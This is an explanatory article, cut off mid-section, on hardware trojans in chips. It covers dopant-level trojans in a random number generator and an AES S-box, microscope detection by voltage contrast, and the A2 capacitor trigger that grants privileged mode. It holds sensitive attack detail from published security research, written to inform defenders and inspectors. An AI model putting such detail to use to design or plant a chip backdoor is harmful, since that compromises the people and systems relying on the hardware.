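# Stealthy hardware trojans and the limits of inspecting finished chips

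## Hardware trojans and the ways a finished chip is inspected

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit made during design, fabrication or transport. It may leak a secret key, give an ordinary program the powers of the operating system, or wear the chip out early. Software is poorly suited to detecting a trojan because every check a program runs depends on the altered circuit. Software updates also can't remove the trojan, since it is part of the silicon.

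The problem is most serious when one party has to rely on a machine that another party controls. Suppose a company wants to depend on the work of an AI agent run by another party, the counterpart. The counterpart offers a box of the same chips that its agent runs on and lets the company open as many as it likes. Engineers grind them down, photograph every layer and find the circuit they expected. But grinding destroys a chip, so the agent has to run on one that nobody has opened. How much the company has learned about that chip depends on where in its manufacture someone could have changed it, and on how the change would appear in the instruments' measurements.

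### From layout file to packaged chip

Engineers first describe a digital chip's behaviour in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language. Design software turns the description into a list of logic gates and their connections, then places the gates on the chip and draws the wires between them. The result is a layout file, usually in the GDSII format, which records the geometry of every layer. The designers send this file to a foundry, the company that manufactures the chip. Few designers could manufacture it themselves. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of $15–20 billion for a leading-edge plant, which is too much for most chip companies and even for nation states.

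Designers usually take gates from a library of standard cells rather than drawing them by hand. These cells are ready-made blocks such as an inverter (which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1) or a NAND gate. Designers place the cells on a grid and leave some of it free of logic to make room for wiring. Filler cells, which compute nothing, occupy that space.

Each cell contains transistors, small switches in the silicon. Their behaviour depends on dopants, impurities that make a region conduct by negative (n) or positive (p) charge carriers. A well is a larger region of one type that holds transistors of the opposite type. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) uses the inverter as an example. One transistor, with p-doped ends in an n-well, connects the output to the supply voltage. The other has n-doped ends and connects the output to ground. A strip of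 polysilicon, a conducting form of silicon, crosses both and carries the input. A low input connects the output to the supply, making it 1, and a high input connects it to ground, making it 0. Changing the dopant in part of a cell can therefore fix its output permanently without changing the wiring.

A chip has several metal layers above its transistors. The lowest layers carry short connections, and the higher ones carry connections that run across the chip. Vias are the small vertical pieces of metal that link one layer to the next. Here the term includes the contacts that reach down to the transistors. Vias appear as bright spots in microscope images. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) relies on these spots to tell cell types apart, because software can detect them even in noisy images.

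The foundry makes a set of masks from the layout file, a step included in the supply chain outline by HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers. A mask is a patterned plate used to print one layer of the design onto a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many copies of the chip. Once the layers are complete, a saw cuts the wafer into separate dies. A packaging firm, often a different company, encloses each die and connects it to the outside, and the chips go on to testers and distributors. An altered mask changes every die printed with it, whereas swapping a finished part in a warehouse affects only that part. Opening a sample of chips is therefore much more likely to reveal an altered mask than a swapped part.

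### What a trojan adds, swaps or removes

Most published trojans have two parts, a trigger that activates under a certain condition and a payload that does the harm. Becker and colleagues describe an early research example in a processor, where the trigger was a particular network packet and the payload gave the sender complete control of the system. Trippel and colleagues describe the ideal trigger as one that needs few or no extra components and depends on dozens of rare events, but is easy for the attacker to activate. The payload must reach a wire that matters for security, or at least pass close to one.

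A trojan doesn't need a trigger. *A2*, a 2016 paper by Yang, Hicks and colleagues, reviews the first fabrication-time attack in the literature, which added about 100 gates to an encryption circuit. The gates varied their power consumption in a pattern that encoded the secret key. They were always active, which made them easier to detect, and the attacker needed physical access to the device to read the signal.

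Trippel and colleagues sort trojans by how the foundry changes the layout. An additive trojan puts new components and wires into free space. A subtractive trojan removes components or wires so that the remaining circuit behaves differently. A substitution trojan, by their definition, replaces logic whose absence is hard to observe. Dorschel and colleagues work with a narrower kind of substitution, in which one standard cell replaces another from the same library. Added circuitry leaves extra shapes for an inspector to find, while swapping in a cell of the same size leaves the number of cells and their outlines unchanged.

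In 2019 Trippel and colleagues knew of no substitution or subtractive trojan that was both stealthy and controllable, and they set both classes aside. That judgement is now dated, because Dorschel and colleagues have since built a backdoor in Ibex, an open-source processor core, by swapping cells that look alike under the microscope.

Additive trojans remain the best-studied class, and the obvious defence is to leave no room for them. Trippel and colleagues measured how well this works on more than 60 layouts of three designs (a processor, an encryption accelerator and a signal-processing accelerator). Some defences had no useful effect. Others reduced the opportunities but still left tens to thousands of distinct ways to fit a known trojan into the layout. A designer also can't pack the whole chip with filler cells whose removal would be noticeable, because that would leave too little room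 for the wires.

### An honest layout and a dishonest foundry

The threat model throughout assumes that the layout file is trustworthy but the foundry or the transport is not. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the finished layout and little else. The attacker cannot enlarge the chip or move existing parts, and does not know which tests the customer will run afterwards. These limits are realistic. A larger chip would be conspicuous, and Trippel and colleagues add that rearranging circuitry could disrupt the chip's timing and delay delivery, which customers usually expect within three months.

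In the scenario of Dorschel and colleagues, a single employee with access to the files can carry out the attack. So can an outsider who intercepts the layout in transit or breaks into the portal through which customers submit it. Ordinary production then builds the change into the chip. The researchers restrict their attacker to swapping cells because they see no practical defence against a foundry that can change anything. Any published detection rate therefore applies only to the kind of attacker the researchers assumed.

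The model also leaves out many possible attacks. The survey *Ten years of hardware Trojans* lists seven scenarios, including attacks by the in-house design team, by suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks and through the design software. The model excludes these three because it assumes an honest layout. The German microelectronics institute IHP followed the production chain from first design to final product for *Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes*, a study for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). According to idw's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024), IHP found that an attacker could impair security or function at every sub-step. Attackers at different stages might also work together, and NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a metric for the severity of such combinations.

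The assumption matters more between two parties who distrust each other than for a chip company checking its own supplier, because the counterpart may have designed the chip or picked the firm that did. A perfect match between chip and layout would then show only that the foundry built what the counterpart ordered, and the inspecting party would still need someone to audit the layout itself.

### Testing, measuring and imaging

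In functional testing, an engineer feeds the chip inputs and checks the outputs against the specification. This does not destroy the chip or require a golden chip, which is a reference chip known or assumed to be free of trojans. Every chip goes through some functional testing, but usually to find manufacturing defects. Becker and colleagues explain that this makes it inefficient against trojans, because test software picks inputs that exercise the gates in the design, which do not include the trojan's. Even if a test happens to set off the trigger, it must also detect the effect. Yang and colleagues observe that most harmless programs run the same way whether or not the processor has wrongly given them extra privileges. Some chips also test themselves, but a foundry that can alter the circuit can alter the self-test too.

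Side-channel comparison uses the physical by-products of computation, such as power use, timing or electromagnetic emission. Extra circuitry draws current and can slow nearby signals, so a chip with a trojan should give slightly different readings from a clean one. This method also leaves the chip intact, but it usually needs a golden chip, and it can miss small trojans. Becker and colleagues put the smallest detectable trojan at roughly 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 of the size of the whole design. Yang and colleagues consider a single extra gate among 100,000, which is well below that limit. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, see a place for power measurements between quick functional tests and slow laboratory work. They train their detector only on readings from benign devices, so the method still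 depends on someone vouching for a set of clean chips.

Imaging at the necessary resolution normally destroys the chip. Technicians remove the package, then strip the die one layer at a time and photograph each layer, typically with a scanning electron microscope (SEM). Thummala and colleagues estimate that such forensic methods take days to weeks per device. Inspectors can compare the pictures with the layout file, so they don't need a golden chip if that file can be trusted. Becker and colleagues describe imaging as the standard way to find a golden chip. Because the process destroys the chip, anyone who wants its power readings as a reference has to take them beforehand or assume that chips made alongside it are also free of trojans. Extra transistors and metal wires usually show up very reliably in the images, but dopant changes usually do not. X-ray and infrared imaging would leave the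 chip intact, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, these methods so far either require a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator, or are limited in the detail they can resolve.

### Hiding from tests or from the microscope

Yang and colleagues describe a general trade-off for attackers between evading testing and evading visual inspection. To get past testing, a trojan needs a trigger that responds only to a long and improbable sequence of events. The conventional trigger is a digital counter made of hundreds of gates, which take up space, draw power and show up in photographs of the chip. Changing the dopants instead adds no gates or wires, so there is little to see under a microscope. But the attacker can then use only the existing circuit, which makes an elaborate trigger very hard to build. Without a trigger, the payload is always active, including during testing.

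Their own trojan, A2, tries to escape the dilemma by storing charge on a capacitor, which replaces the hundreds of gates with something the size of one. It is slightly more visible in the metal layers than a dopant change. They accept this because every chip is tested after fabrication, while delayering is too expensive for ordinary use. That reasoning depends on normal commercial practice, which the company with the counterpart's box of chips does not follow. An attacker who expects delayering has reason to prefer changes that microscopes miss, even if testing is more likely to reveal them.

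The trade-off is also less strict than it sounds. Trippel and colleagues consider dopant trojans detectable by testing after fabrication because they are simple and hard to control. Becker and colleagues, however, used dopants to weaken a design derived from Intel's random number generator, and it still passed both its built-in self-test and a standard suite of statistical tests. Their trojan did not have to be dormant to pass. Much seems to depend on the circuit attacked, since a wrong sum is easy to detect, while a number drawn from too small a set of possibilities looks as random as any other.

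### Trojans outside the laboratory

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, covered design, fabrication and packaging and still found a striking lack of publicly confirmed cases. No fabrication trojan appears to have been publicly confirmed in 2025 or 2026 either. Thummala and colleagues based their 2026 account of the danger on research showing that such trojans can stay dormant during ordinary tests.

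This silence in the public record is hard to interpret. Takshashila attributes it in part to the difficulty of detecting a well-designed backdoor. Trojans may also really be rare, since no foundry wants its customers to identify it as untrustworthy, as a commentary on A2 in Communications of the ACM notes. Buyers delayer so few chips that a handful of trojans in the field would barely change the public record. The record is therefore better evidence against widespread tampering than against tampering with a single chip meant for a single customer.

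People confuse several kinds of report with evidence of fabrication trojans. The best-known is Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 claim that Chinese spies had planted backdoors in motherboards for prominent customers, including the US Department of Defense. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, all of those customers strongly denied it, and most such reports have ended in the same exchange of allegations. The claim concerned circuit boards, so even if true it would not show that a foundry had altered a chip. A backdoor added at the design stage is also different from a fabrication trojan, because it is already in the layout file. The finished chip matches the file, so comparing the two does not reveal the backdoor. Counterfeiting is well documented, but a fake chip may be unreliable without being malicious. Becker and colleagues mention VisionTech, a chip broker that US prosecutors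 charged in 2010 with selling fakes, many of them destined for uses such as train brakes and missile control.

Tampering after manufacture, by contrast, has clear and recent examples in the hardware wallets that store people's cryptocurrency keys. Grand (2026), in *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant*, took apart a genuine wallet into which someone had fitted an extra circuit board with its own microcontroller and cellular modem. The board monitored the signals to the wallet's display, picked out the letters of the recovery phrase (the words from which anyone can restore the wallet) and sent them over the mobile network. The attackers had put in a smaller battery to make room. According to Cyberedio's *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant*, a course page on the teardown, that battery caught the attention of the person who had bought the wallet second-hand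 in Thailand.

Grand also examined two wallets from a rival maker, Trezor, and in these the attackers had replaced the main chip. One came from Facebook Marketplace in Canada and the other from a TikTok shop, according to *В кошельках Trezor также обнаружены шпионские чипы* (Antipov, 2026). Instead of generating a random recovery phrase, each wallet issued one of about a dozen that the thieves already knew. Trezor's software is supposed to detect altered firmware, the program stored in the chip, but the substitute chip passed the check by first presenting a copy of the genuine firmware, then handed control to the altered version.

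These swaps are not hardware trojans in the strict sense, but they show that an attack in transport is practical. Grand describes an earlier series of doctored Trezors, from a Russian marketplace, in which the original microcontroller had been replaced with an unlocked version. An inspector who delayered the replacement would probably have found every layer correct, because the malicious part was the program stored in the chip.

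## Trojans made by changing dopants, and the microscope method that reveals them

An inspector who checks photographs of a chip against its layout file compares shapes. A change of dopant can pass this check because it alters the circuit but leaves every wire and transistor outline in place. Becker and colleagues published trojans of this kind in 2013 and extended the work in 2014. They concluded that if even a delayered chip can hide a trojan, an inspector cannot certify a golden chip, and the detection methods that need one have no reference. In 2014, researchers from Mitsubishi Electric and Ritsumeikan University replied that the change is visible under an electron microscope.

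### How a dopant fixes a gate's output

The boundary between p-doped and n-doped silicon, called a junction, lets current through in only one direction. In a normal inverter, junctions electrically isolate the ends of each transistor from the surrounding well. The upper transistor, which connects to the supply, has p-doped ends in an n-well, and the lower one, which connects to ground, has n-doped ends in a p-well.

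The trojan inverter of Becker and colleagues always outputs 1. Both ends of its upper transistor contain n dopant instead of p, the same type as the well, so no junction separates them from it. Because n-wells normally connect to the supply, the output is now permanently connected to it too. In the lower transistor, only the end next to ground contains the wrong dopant, p instead of n. Its metal contact now connects to the p-well instead of the transistor, which cuts the output off from ground. Without this second change, a high input would connect the supply to ground through the inverter.

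The two inverters differ only in their dopant masks. Their metal, polysilicon, wells and active areas (the patches of silicon that receive dopant) are identical. Becker and colleagues had good reason to think a foundry could do this, because some commercial chips already use a very similar technique to protect their designs from copying. A rival who delayers such a chip sees ordinary gates and reconstructs the wrong circuit.

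### A random number generator with 32 unknown bits

Becker and colleagues first changed the dopants in a design they derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Programs use random numbers as cryptographic keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read messages encrypted with them.

The generator consists of a physical noise source and a digital part that turns the noise into 128-bit numbers. The last digital stage has two 128-bit registers, K and c. To produce a random number r, it adds 1 to c and encrypts the result with AES, the most widely used cipher, with K as the key:

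r = AES_K(c + 1)

It then encrypts the next two counter values and mixes the results into K and c, so both registers change after every number. Fresh noise also enters both registers after at most 512 numbers.

Someone who knows neither register, K nor c, has a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing r. The trojan fixes all 128 bits of K and all but n bits of c at values the attacker knows, so only the remaining n bits are secret. With n = 32, the trojan fixes 224 of the 256 bits. Each bit sits in a flip-flop, a storage cell of 32 transistors, and the dopant change affects four of them, so the trojan alters 896 transistors in total.

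The number of possible values falls from 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38, to 2^32, about 4.3 billion. A computer testing a billion candidates a second would take about 10^22 years to try the full set, but less than five seconds to try the reduced one. Becker's co-author Christof Paar similarly contrasts a few seconds with the lifetime of the universe in a lecture, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Hardware Trojans* (Paar, 2022).

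### Why the tests still pass

The generator tests itself at each power-up. It disconnects the noise source, feeds a fixed and publicly documented kind of bit stream through the digital part, and reduces the last four outputs (512 bits) to a 32-bit checksum, which the chip compares with a value wired into it. The trojan changes the four outputs, but many different outputs share each checksum. About one choice of constants in 4.3 billion gives the expected value, and an attacker can search for one in simulation long before any chip is made. The self-test still catches real manufacturing defects, so its results look normal. Its remaining stage checks the noise source, which the trojan does not change.

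Chips often have test connections that let an engineer read the registers directly. According to Becker and colleagues, Intel left these out of the generator because an attacker could use them too. Anyone testing the finished circuit could therefore rely only on the self-test and the numbers the generator produced.

Becker and colleagues tested the numbers with a suite of statistical tests from NIST, the US standards institute. These tests look for patterns, such as too many ones or sequences that recur too often. AES is very good at removing patterns. Even two inputs that differ in a few bits give outputs with no apparent relation. With n = 32, the trojan passed every test in the suite. The tests only measure whether the numbers look random, so they can't detect whether somebody knows most of the input to AES.

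Repeated outputs can reveal the trojan, however. If there are only 2^32 possible outputs, the first repeat should turn up after roughly 80,000 draws, or a little over a megabyte of data. A sound generator would practically never repeat a 128-bit number. Paar mentions searching for repeats to expose a different trojan with 32 random bits, and the same arithmetic applies here. The test leaves the chip intact, so the company could run it on the same machine that the counterpart's agent uses, provided it can read the generator directly. The attacker could respond by leaving more bits unknown. With n = 64, the first repeat would take more than five billion draws, but the attacker would then have to search up to 2^64 candidates to recover a number.

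To defeat the self-test, an attacker must know the test inputs before the chip is made. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) therefore proposes making the inputs depend on a key that the user, or a third party the user trusts, programs into each chip after manufacture. Alternatively, a remote system could supply different inputs for every test. Constants that happen to give the right checksum for one set of inputs would almost certainly fail on another. The foundry could still tamper with this self-test, as with any other. Designers also have to build it in from the start, so it does not help a company that receives finished chips of an older design.

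### A key that leaks through power use

The other case study leaves every output of the circuit correct. It targets an S-box, the part of AES that replaces each byte with another according to a fixed table. A chip's power use depends slightly on the data it handles, and an attacker who measures it over many encryptions can often work out the key. Designers can counter this with special logic styles, and Becker and colleagues chose one called iMDPL. It computes each signal together with its inverse, so that the numbers of ones and zeros stay equal, and it resets the gates between steps. A random mask bit also decides which wire carries the signal and which the inverse.

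Becker and colleagues altered two standard cells in one gate of this protected S-box. They changed the dopants to turn some transistors into permanent connections and to weaken others. For one combination of inputs, an altered cell opens a path from the supply to ground. The current through this path makes the gate use more energy, but the weakened transistors cannot pull the output up far enough to change its logical value.

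In Becker and colleagues' simulations, the unaltered gate used between 61 and 68 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per operation, depending on its inputs. The altered gate used about 120 when its first input was 1 and its second was 0, and between 59 and 64 otherwise. The mask bit barely changed the 120 figure, so masking no longer hid the data. An attacker who knows which gate was altered can predict its power use under each possible key and check which prediction best matches the measurements. For the correct key, the correlation between predicted and simulated power use reached 0.997.

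An evaluator without that knowledge would learn little. Becker and colleagues tried several standard power attacks on both the altered and original S-boxes. One worked equally well on both, because of a known weakness in this style of logic, and the others failed on both. They had chosen the gate's position with these attacks in mind. They concede that a different attack might reveal the leak, so the result holds for an evaluator whose methods the attacker can look up, for example in a published standard.

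### What Becker and colleagues built

Becker and colleagues worked entirely in design software, drawing the altered cells with an open library for a 45 nm process and simulating their electrical behaviour. They did not have a chip made, with or without the trojan, and did not work on an actual Intel processor. The simulated power traces of the S-box contain no measurement noise and no activity from the rest of the cipher, so the leak would be harder to read on a real device.

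This does not much weaken the arguments about the self-test and the statistical tests, since they depend on logic that simulation reproduces well. It matters more for the claim about microscopes, which Becker and colleagues inferred from the general state of reverse engineering and the commercial use of dopants as camouflage, without testing it on a sample. In both versions of their paper, they grant that a dedicated setup might identify dopant types, but call this impractical for a design with millions of small transistors. They describe the changes as "practically invisible" to optical reverse engineering in the 2013 version and, slightly more cautiously, as "very close to invisible" in the 2014 version.

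### Reading dopants from the brightness of contacts

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) replied in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*. They used passive voltage contrast, a technique engineers already used to find faults in chips. It shows differences in electrical connection as differences in brightness, and dopants determine how a contact connects to the silicon beneath it.

A scanning electron microscope scans a beam of electrons across the sample point by point. Each point emits electrons of its own, called secondary electrons, and a detector counts them to set the brightness of one pixel. At a suitable beam voltage, more electrons leave the surface than the beam delivers, so the surface becomes positively charged. Electrons then flow in from elsewhere in the silicon to replace those lost.

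A contact's supply of electrons depends on the size of the conducting region attached to it. If an end of a transistor has the same dopant type as its well, the contact connects to the whole well and can draw many electrons from it. If the types differ, the junction between them restricts the flow of electrons to the contact. A poorly supplied contact stays positive and pulls back some of the secondary electrons. Fewer then reach the detector, so the contact looks dark, while a well-supplied contact looks bright.

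Sugawara and colleagues tested this on a chip made in a 180 nm process by the Japanese manufacturer Rohm. (Process generations, or nodes, are named by a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean smaller transistors.) The chip held an array of cells whose function depends only on dopants, a design meant to hinder reverse engineering. The array contained ten copies of each of ten configurations. The researchers polished the chip down to the contact layer, where the metal contacts meet the transistors, and imaged it with three instruments. The configurations were hardly distinguishable under an optical microscope. An electron microscope showed clear differences between contacts, and a focused ion beam, which scans the surface with ions instead of electrons, showed some of them.

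The contrast depended on the magnification. At ×100 and ×400 the electron microscope showed no usable difference. At higher settings Sugawara and colleagues recorded the following:

| Dopant and well | Where it occurs in the inverters | ×1,500 | ×6,000 to ×30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p in n-well | normal upper transistor | white | dark grey |
| n in n-well | altered upper transistor | black | light grey |
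| n in p-well | normal lower transistor | black | black |
| p in p-well | altered end of lower transistor | black | white |

At the higher magnifications all four combinations differ, and the two with matching types are the brightest, as the explanation predicts. At ×1,500 only p dopant in an n-well stands out. That should still be enough to reveal the trojan inverter, because the contacts of its upper transistor would turn from white to black. It should also reveal a gate stuck at 0, where one end of the upper transistor changes in the same way. An inspector may therefore not need to tell all four combinations apart to detect this particular trojan.

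An inspector can't identify the dopant type from a contact's shade alone, because the shade changes with magnification. The contact that is white at ×1,500 is dark grey at ×6,000. Even an unmodified chip has some regions with the same dopant type as the well around them, which designers use to connect the wells to the supply and to ground. The inspector therefore has to know which type belongs under each contact. The layout file includes the dopant masks, so it provides this information if it is trustworthy.

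### The number of photographs

Inspectors don't need a detailed picture of the contact layer to trace a chip's wires, but they do need one to look for dopant trojans. Sugawara and colleagues consider this layer about as expensive to photograph as the lowest metal layer if ×1,500 magnification is enough. Telling all four combinations apart takes four times that magnification. Each picture then covers a quarter of the width and a quarter of the height, so inspectors need up to 16 times as many pictures.

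The 2015 journal version of *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* estimates how many pictures are needed to cover an AES core, a block of about 15,000 gates. In the paper's 180 nm process, the core occupies about 411,000 square micrometres, including room for wiring. A picture at ×1,500 covers 63 by 84 micrometres, so the core needs about 77 pictures, or roughly five for every thousand gates. Including the 16-fold increase would bring the total to more than 1,200.

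For one cipher block, that takes an afternoon or a few days, depending on the microscope, but for a whole processor it is a large project. Sugawara and colleagues expect their figure to scale to more advanced nodes, where the smaller cells need proportionally higher magnification. At the same rate, a chip with 100 million gates would take about half a million pictures at the lower setting and eight million at the higher one. In an ordinary scan, analysts stitch together up to 1,000 pictures, according to *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a system for scoring the severity of attacks that involve reverse engineering.

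People disagree about whether the method is practical mostly because some consider a single microscope session, which is cheap, and others consider a complete search of a large chip, which costs much more. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (Vijayakumar, Patil and colleagues, 2019), a survey co-written by Paar, lists passive voltage contrast as a low-cost way to detect doping. Dubrova and colleagues say that dopant trojans can be detected in theory, but that this is extremely difficult in large modern designs. They treat the 16-fold increase as typical, whereas Sugawara and colleagues gave it as a maximum. An inspector can cut the cost by photographing only the circuits where a few fixed bits would do the most harm, such as random number generators and key storage, but this finds the trojan only if the attacker chose one of those circuits.

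### What the reply settles

Sugawara and colleagues refuted the claim that dopant changes are invisible in principle, and Paar accepted this in his 2022 lecture. Inspectors can therefore check a golden chip's dopants again, at least if they destroy the chip. Because Becker and colleagues' trojan is in the masks, thoroughly examining one chip could be enough to find it.

Their experiment was a favourable case, however. They knew the chip, its cells repeated in a regular array, and only the dopants varied between configurations. The 180 nm node was already old in 2014, and its nominal feature size was four times that of the 45 nm library in which Becker and colleagues had designed their trojan. Nobody had to find an unknown change among millions of normal contacts, so the experiment did not measure the false negative or false positive rate of such a search. Dust, uneven polishing or damage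 could also change a contact's brightness, and on a large chip even a low false positive rate would flag many normal contacts.

Sugawara and colleagues also noticed that a microscope method that exposes trojans exposes legitimate camouflage too, where a designer uses dopants to hide a chip's design. They left open whether chip designers can expose trojans without also exposing camouflage. This could matter in a dispute with a counterpart, because a camouflaged chip contains the same kind of irregular contacts that an inspector would look for, and its owner has a commercial reason to withhold the dopant masks that would explain them.

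### Transistors that are weaker than they should be

Besides swapping n-type doping for p-type or the reverse, a foundry can dope a transistor with the correct type but over a smaller area. The narrower doped strip carries less current, which weakens the transistor and may make the gate switch more slowly. Dubrova and colleagues call trojans parametric when they weaken components, for instance by thinning a wire, and functional when they add or remove components.

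Early parametric trojans were meant to make chips wear out too fast. In *Exploiting Semiconductor Properties for Hardware Trojans*, Shiyanovskii, Wolff and colleagues (2009) examined how a foundry could cause this by departing from its design rules and process settings. Such damage is hard to detect by testing because it builds up gradually. Becker and colleagues thought this approach had limited use, since an attacker can hardly predict when a given chip will fail and gains nothing beyond the failure itself.

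*Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (Ghandali, Moos and colleagues, 2019) describes a later and much more precise design. The original circuit runs a small cipher called PRESENT and splits every secret value into three random shares, so power measurements reveal nothing useful as long as the shares stay evenly distributed. The trojan lengthens the delay on selected paths that keep the distribution even. The chip is secure at normal speed. Raising the clock frequency above the specified maximum first causes errors. At a still higher frequency, the errors on the slow paths cancel out and the results are correct again, but the shares are now uneven and the key leaks through power use.

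Ghandali and colleagues had chips made in 90 nm and 65 nm processes and confirmed by measurement that the leak appears only when triggered. The attacker triggers it with the clock, which weakens the view that trojans without added logic are necessarily simple and hard to control. The experiment does not show, however, that such a trojan can be free of visible traces. Slight changes to a few transistors are enough in principle, but these chips needed a few additional cells. The cells took up less than half a percent of the cipher's area, but an inspector with good images and a trustworthy layout file could find them.

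Sugawara and colleagues did not test whether passive voltage contrast reveals a transistor that is merely weakened, but it seems unlikely to. Their method shows which type of dopant lies under a contact and which type of well surrounds it, and weakening a transistor changes neither. The doped region is somewhat smaller, which might shift the brightness a little, but brightness also varies among sound contacts. The method would probably still find the trojan S-box, because it combines weakened transistors with others whose dopant type has changed. A trojan made only of weakened transistors might well escape. Measuring the delay of the affected path looks more promising, provided the tester knows which path to measure and how fast it should be.

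Heavy doping under a transistor's gate, where the current flows, presents a similar problem. It can leave the transistor permanently on while the dopant under its contacts stays the same. Farheen, Botero and colleagues (2021), in *Proof of Reverse Engineering Barrier*, describe a camouflage technique they call covert gates, which uses these transistors alongside others that are permanently off because a thin insulating layer interrupts their contact.

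Farheen and colleagues tested whether an electron microscope can distinguish these dummy contacts from real ones. A dummy contact should look darker if its insulating gap prevents it from replacing lost electrons. They made test structures with a 17 nm gap and imaged them at beam energies from 1 to 25 kiloelectronvolts, varying the exposure time per pixel by a factor of about 100. The brightness of real and dummy contacts overlapped heavily, and neither manual analysis nor machine learning separated them reliably. The researchers suspect that charge leaks across such a narrow gap. The result may not apply exactly to real chips, because the test structures were not part of a working chip and used gold, which the laboratory found easier to deposit. But it suggests that an attacker who can modify contacts as well as dopants could evade detection by voltage contrast.

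Permanently fixed inputs can also enable trojans more complex than a stuck bit. Paar describes a cipher coprocessor that appears to encrypt normally but hides the key in a value sent with each message. The function a reverse engineer would infer from images of its control logic differs from the one the chip performs, because six signals are connected to inputs that have no effect. The design has about 16,700 gates, practically the same as the original. However, it requires a dishonest designer to arrange the logic around the dummy inputs. It therefore falls outside a threat model that assumes an honest layout, but a counterpart who designed the chip could build it.

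### Dopant imaging at smaller nodes

For chips newer than 180 nm, the public evidence is incomplete. Voltage contrast still works at 40 nm. IOActive's *New Academic Paper* (2025) describes how the security company's researchers used a focused ion beam to read secret data from the Raspberry Pi RP2350, a commodity microcontroller. The data is stored in antifuses, tiny insulating layers that programming either breaks down or leaves intact, and the difference shows in the brightness of the contacts above them. The work took a day of preparation and a few hours at the instrument. The simple form of the method could not distinguish between two neighbouring rows of memory that share contacts. The result is encouraging for inspectors because the chip was a commercial product rather than a test chip designed to be easy to inspect, but IOActive detected broken insulation, not dopant types.

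Failure-analysis laboratories have mapped dopants at an even smaller scale, in individual 14 nm transistors, using scanning capacitance microscopy, which moves a fine electrical probe across the sample's surface. The surface must be prepared carefully, because even slight damage from cutting the sample destroys the signal. The technique suits engineers who already know which transistor has failed, but an inspector looking for a trojan usually doesn't know where to look, and probing every transistor on a processor is infeasible.

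Recent work on chip security mostly still treats dopants as hidden. In *ProCamo*, Kim, Jeong and Lee (2026) present camouflaged gates for a 28 nm process and describe an earlier type, in which gates differ only in the voltage at which their transistors switch on, as physically indistinguishable. Doping is one common way to set that voltage. Hepp and colleagues use Becker's trojan as a case study but state that an electron microscope cannot detect the change. Neither group tested its claim, and as a general statement Hepp's conflicts with the dopant differences that Sugawara and colleagues photographed in 2014. It may still hold for someone inspecting a 28 nm chip today, because nobody appears to have published a search of an entire chip for dopant changes at that size or below.

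## A2, a trojan triggered by charge on a capacitor

A2 adds a small circuit in free space on the chip. This makes it easier to see than a dopant change, which is nearly invisible, but allows an elaborate trigger that responds to a pattern of activity ordinary programs almost never produce. Yang and colleagues had the trojan manufactured inside a working processor and tested ten copies, so the evidence for A2 comes from real chips as well as simulation.

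### How a switching wire fills the capacitor

A capacitor stores electric charge, and its voltage rises as the charge increases. A2 has a small capacitor, Cunit, and a larger one, Cmain. Transistors connect both to a processor wire whose value rarely changes in normal use. While this wire is low, Cunit charges to the supply voltage, VDD. When the wire goes high, the transistors disconnect Cunit from the supply and connect it to Cmain, and charge flows between the two until their voltages are equal. Here, a toggle means one change of the wire from low to high.

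The size of each step follows from the fact that the total charge stays the same. Before the toggle, the two capacitors hold Cunit × VDD and Cmain × V0, where V0 is the voltage on Cmain. Afterwards they share this charge at a single voltage, which is higher than V0 by

ΔV = Cunit × (VDD − V0) / (Cunit + Cmain)

Suppose Cmain is ten times as large as Cunit, starts empty and does not leak. Each toggle then raises the voltage on Cmain by one eleventh of the difference between it and the supply voltage. With a supply of 1 volt, the first toggle adds 0.091 volts and the second 0.083. After n toggles the voltage is 1 − (10/11)^n, which gives 0.487 volts after seven toggles and 0.533 after eight. If the threshold is half the supply voltage, the eighth toggle sets off the trigger.

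Real capacitors this small lose charge all the time, and A2 depends on that. If the wire toggles only now and then, Cmain drains between toggles and its voltage stays near zero. The voltage can reach the threshold, Vth, only if each toggle brings in more charge than leaks away before the next one. Guo, Zhu and colleagues, in *When Capacitors Attack*, express this as a minimum toggling frequency:

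f > Ileak / (Cunit × (VDD − Vth))

Ileak is the leakage current, which drains the capacitor. The capacitor therefore reaches its threshold only if the toggles come in a rapid burst, whereas a digital counter would reach eight even if they came a minute apart. Leakage also resets the trigger after an attack, once the wire stops toggling.

### From the capacitor to the privilege bit

Yang and colleagues put A2 into the OR1200, a simple open-source processor. One of its flip-flops holds the privilege bit, which is 0 for ordinary programs and 1 for the operating system. When the voltage on Cmain crosses the threshold, a detector circuit changes its output. That output feeds one extra gate on the flip-flop's reset wire, and the privilege bit changes from 0 to 1. The program running at that moment then has full control of the processor.

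A2's trigger input is the wire that signals a division by zero. Ordinary programs hardly ever divide by zero, and certainly not many times in a row. A malicious program can divide by zero in a loop without alerting the operating system, because the OR1200 only sets a flag in response.

A second version has two capacitor triggers, connected to the wires that indicate signed and unsigned division. Both triggers must be active at the same time, so a program has to keep alternating between the two kinds of division. This makes accidental activation even less likely. In the test chip, the second version changed a different, unused bit, which let the researchers observe the two versions separately.

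### Why simulation and testing miss it

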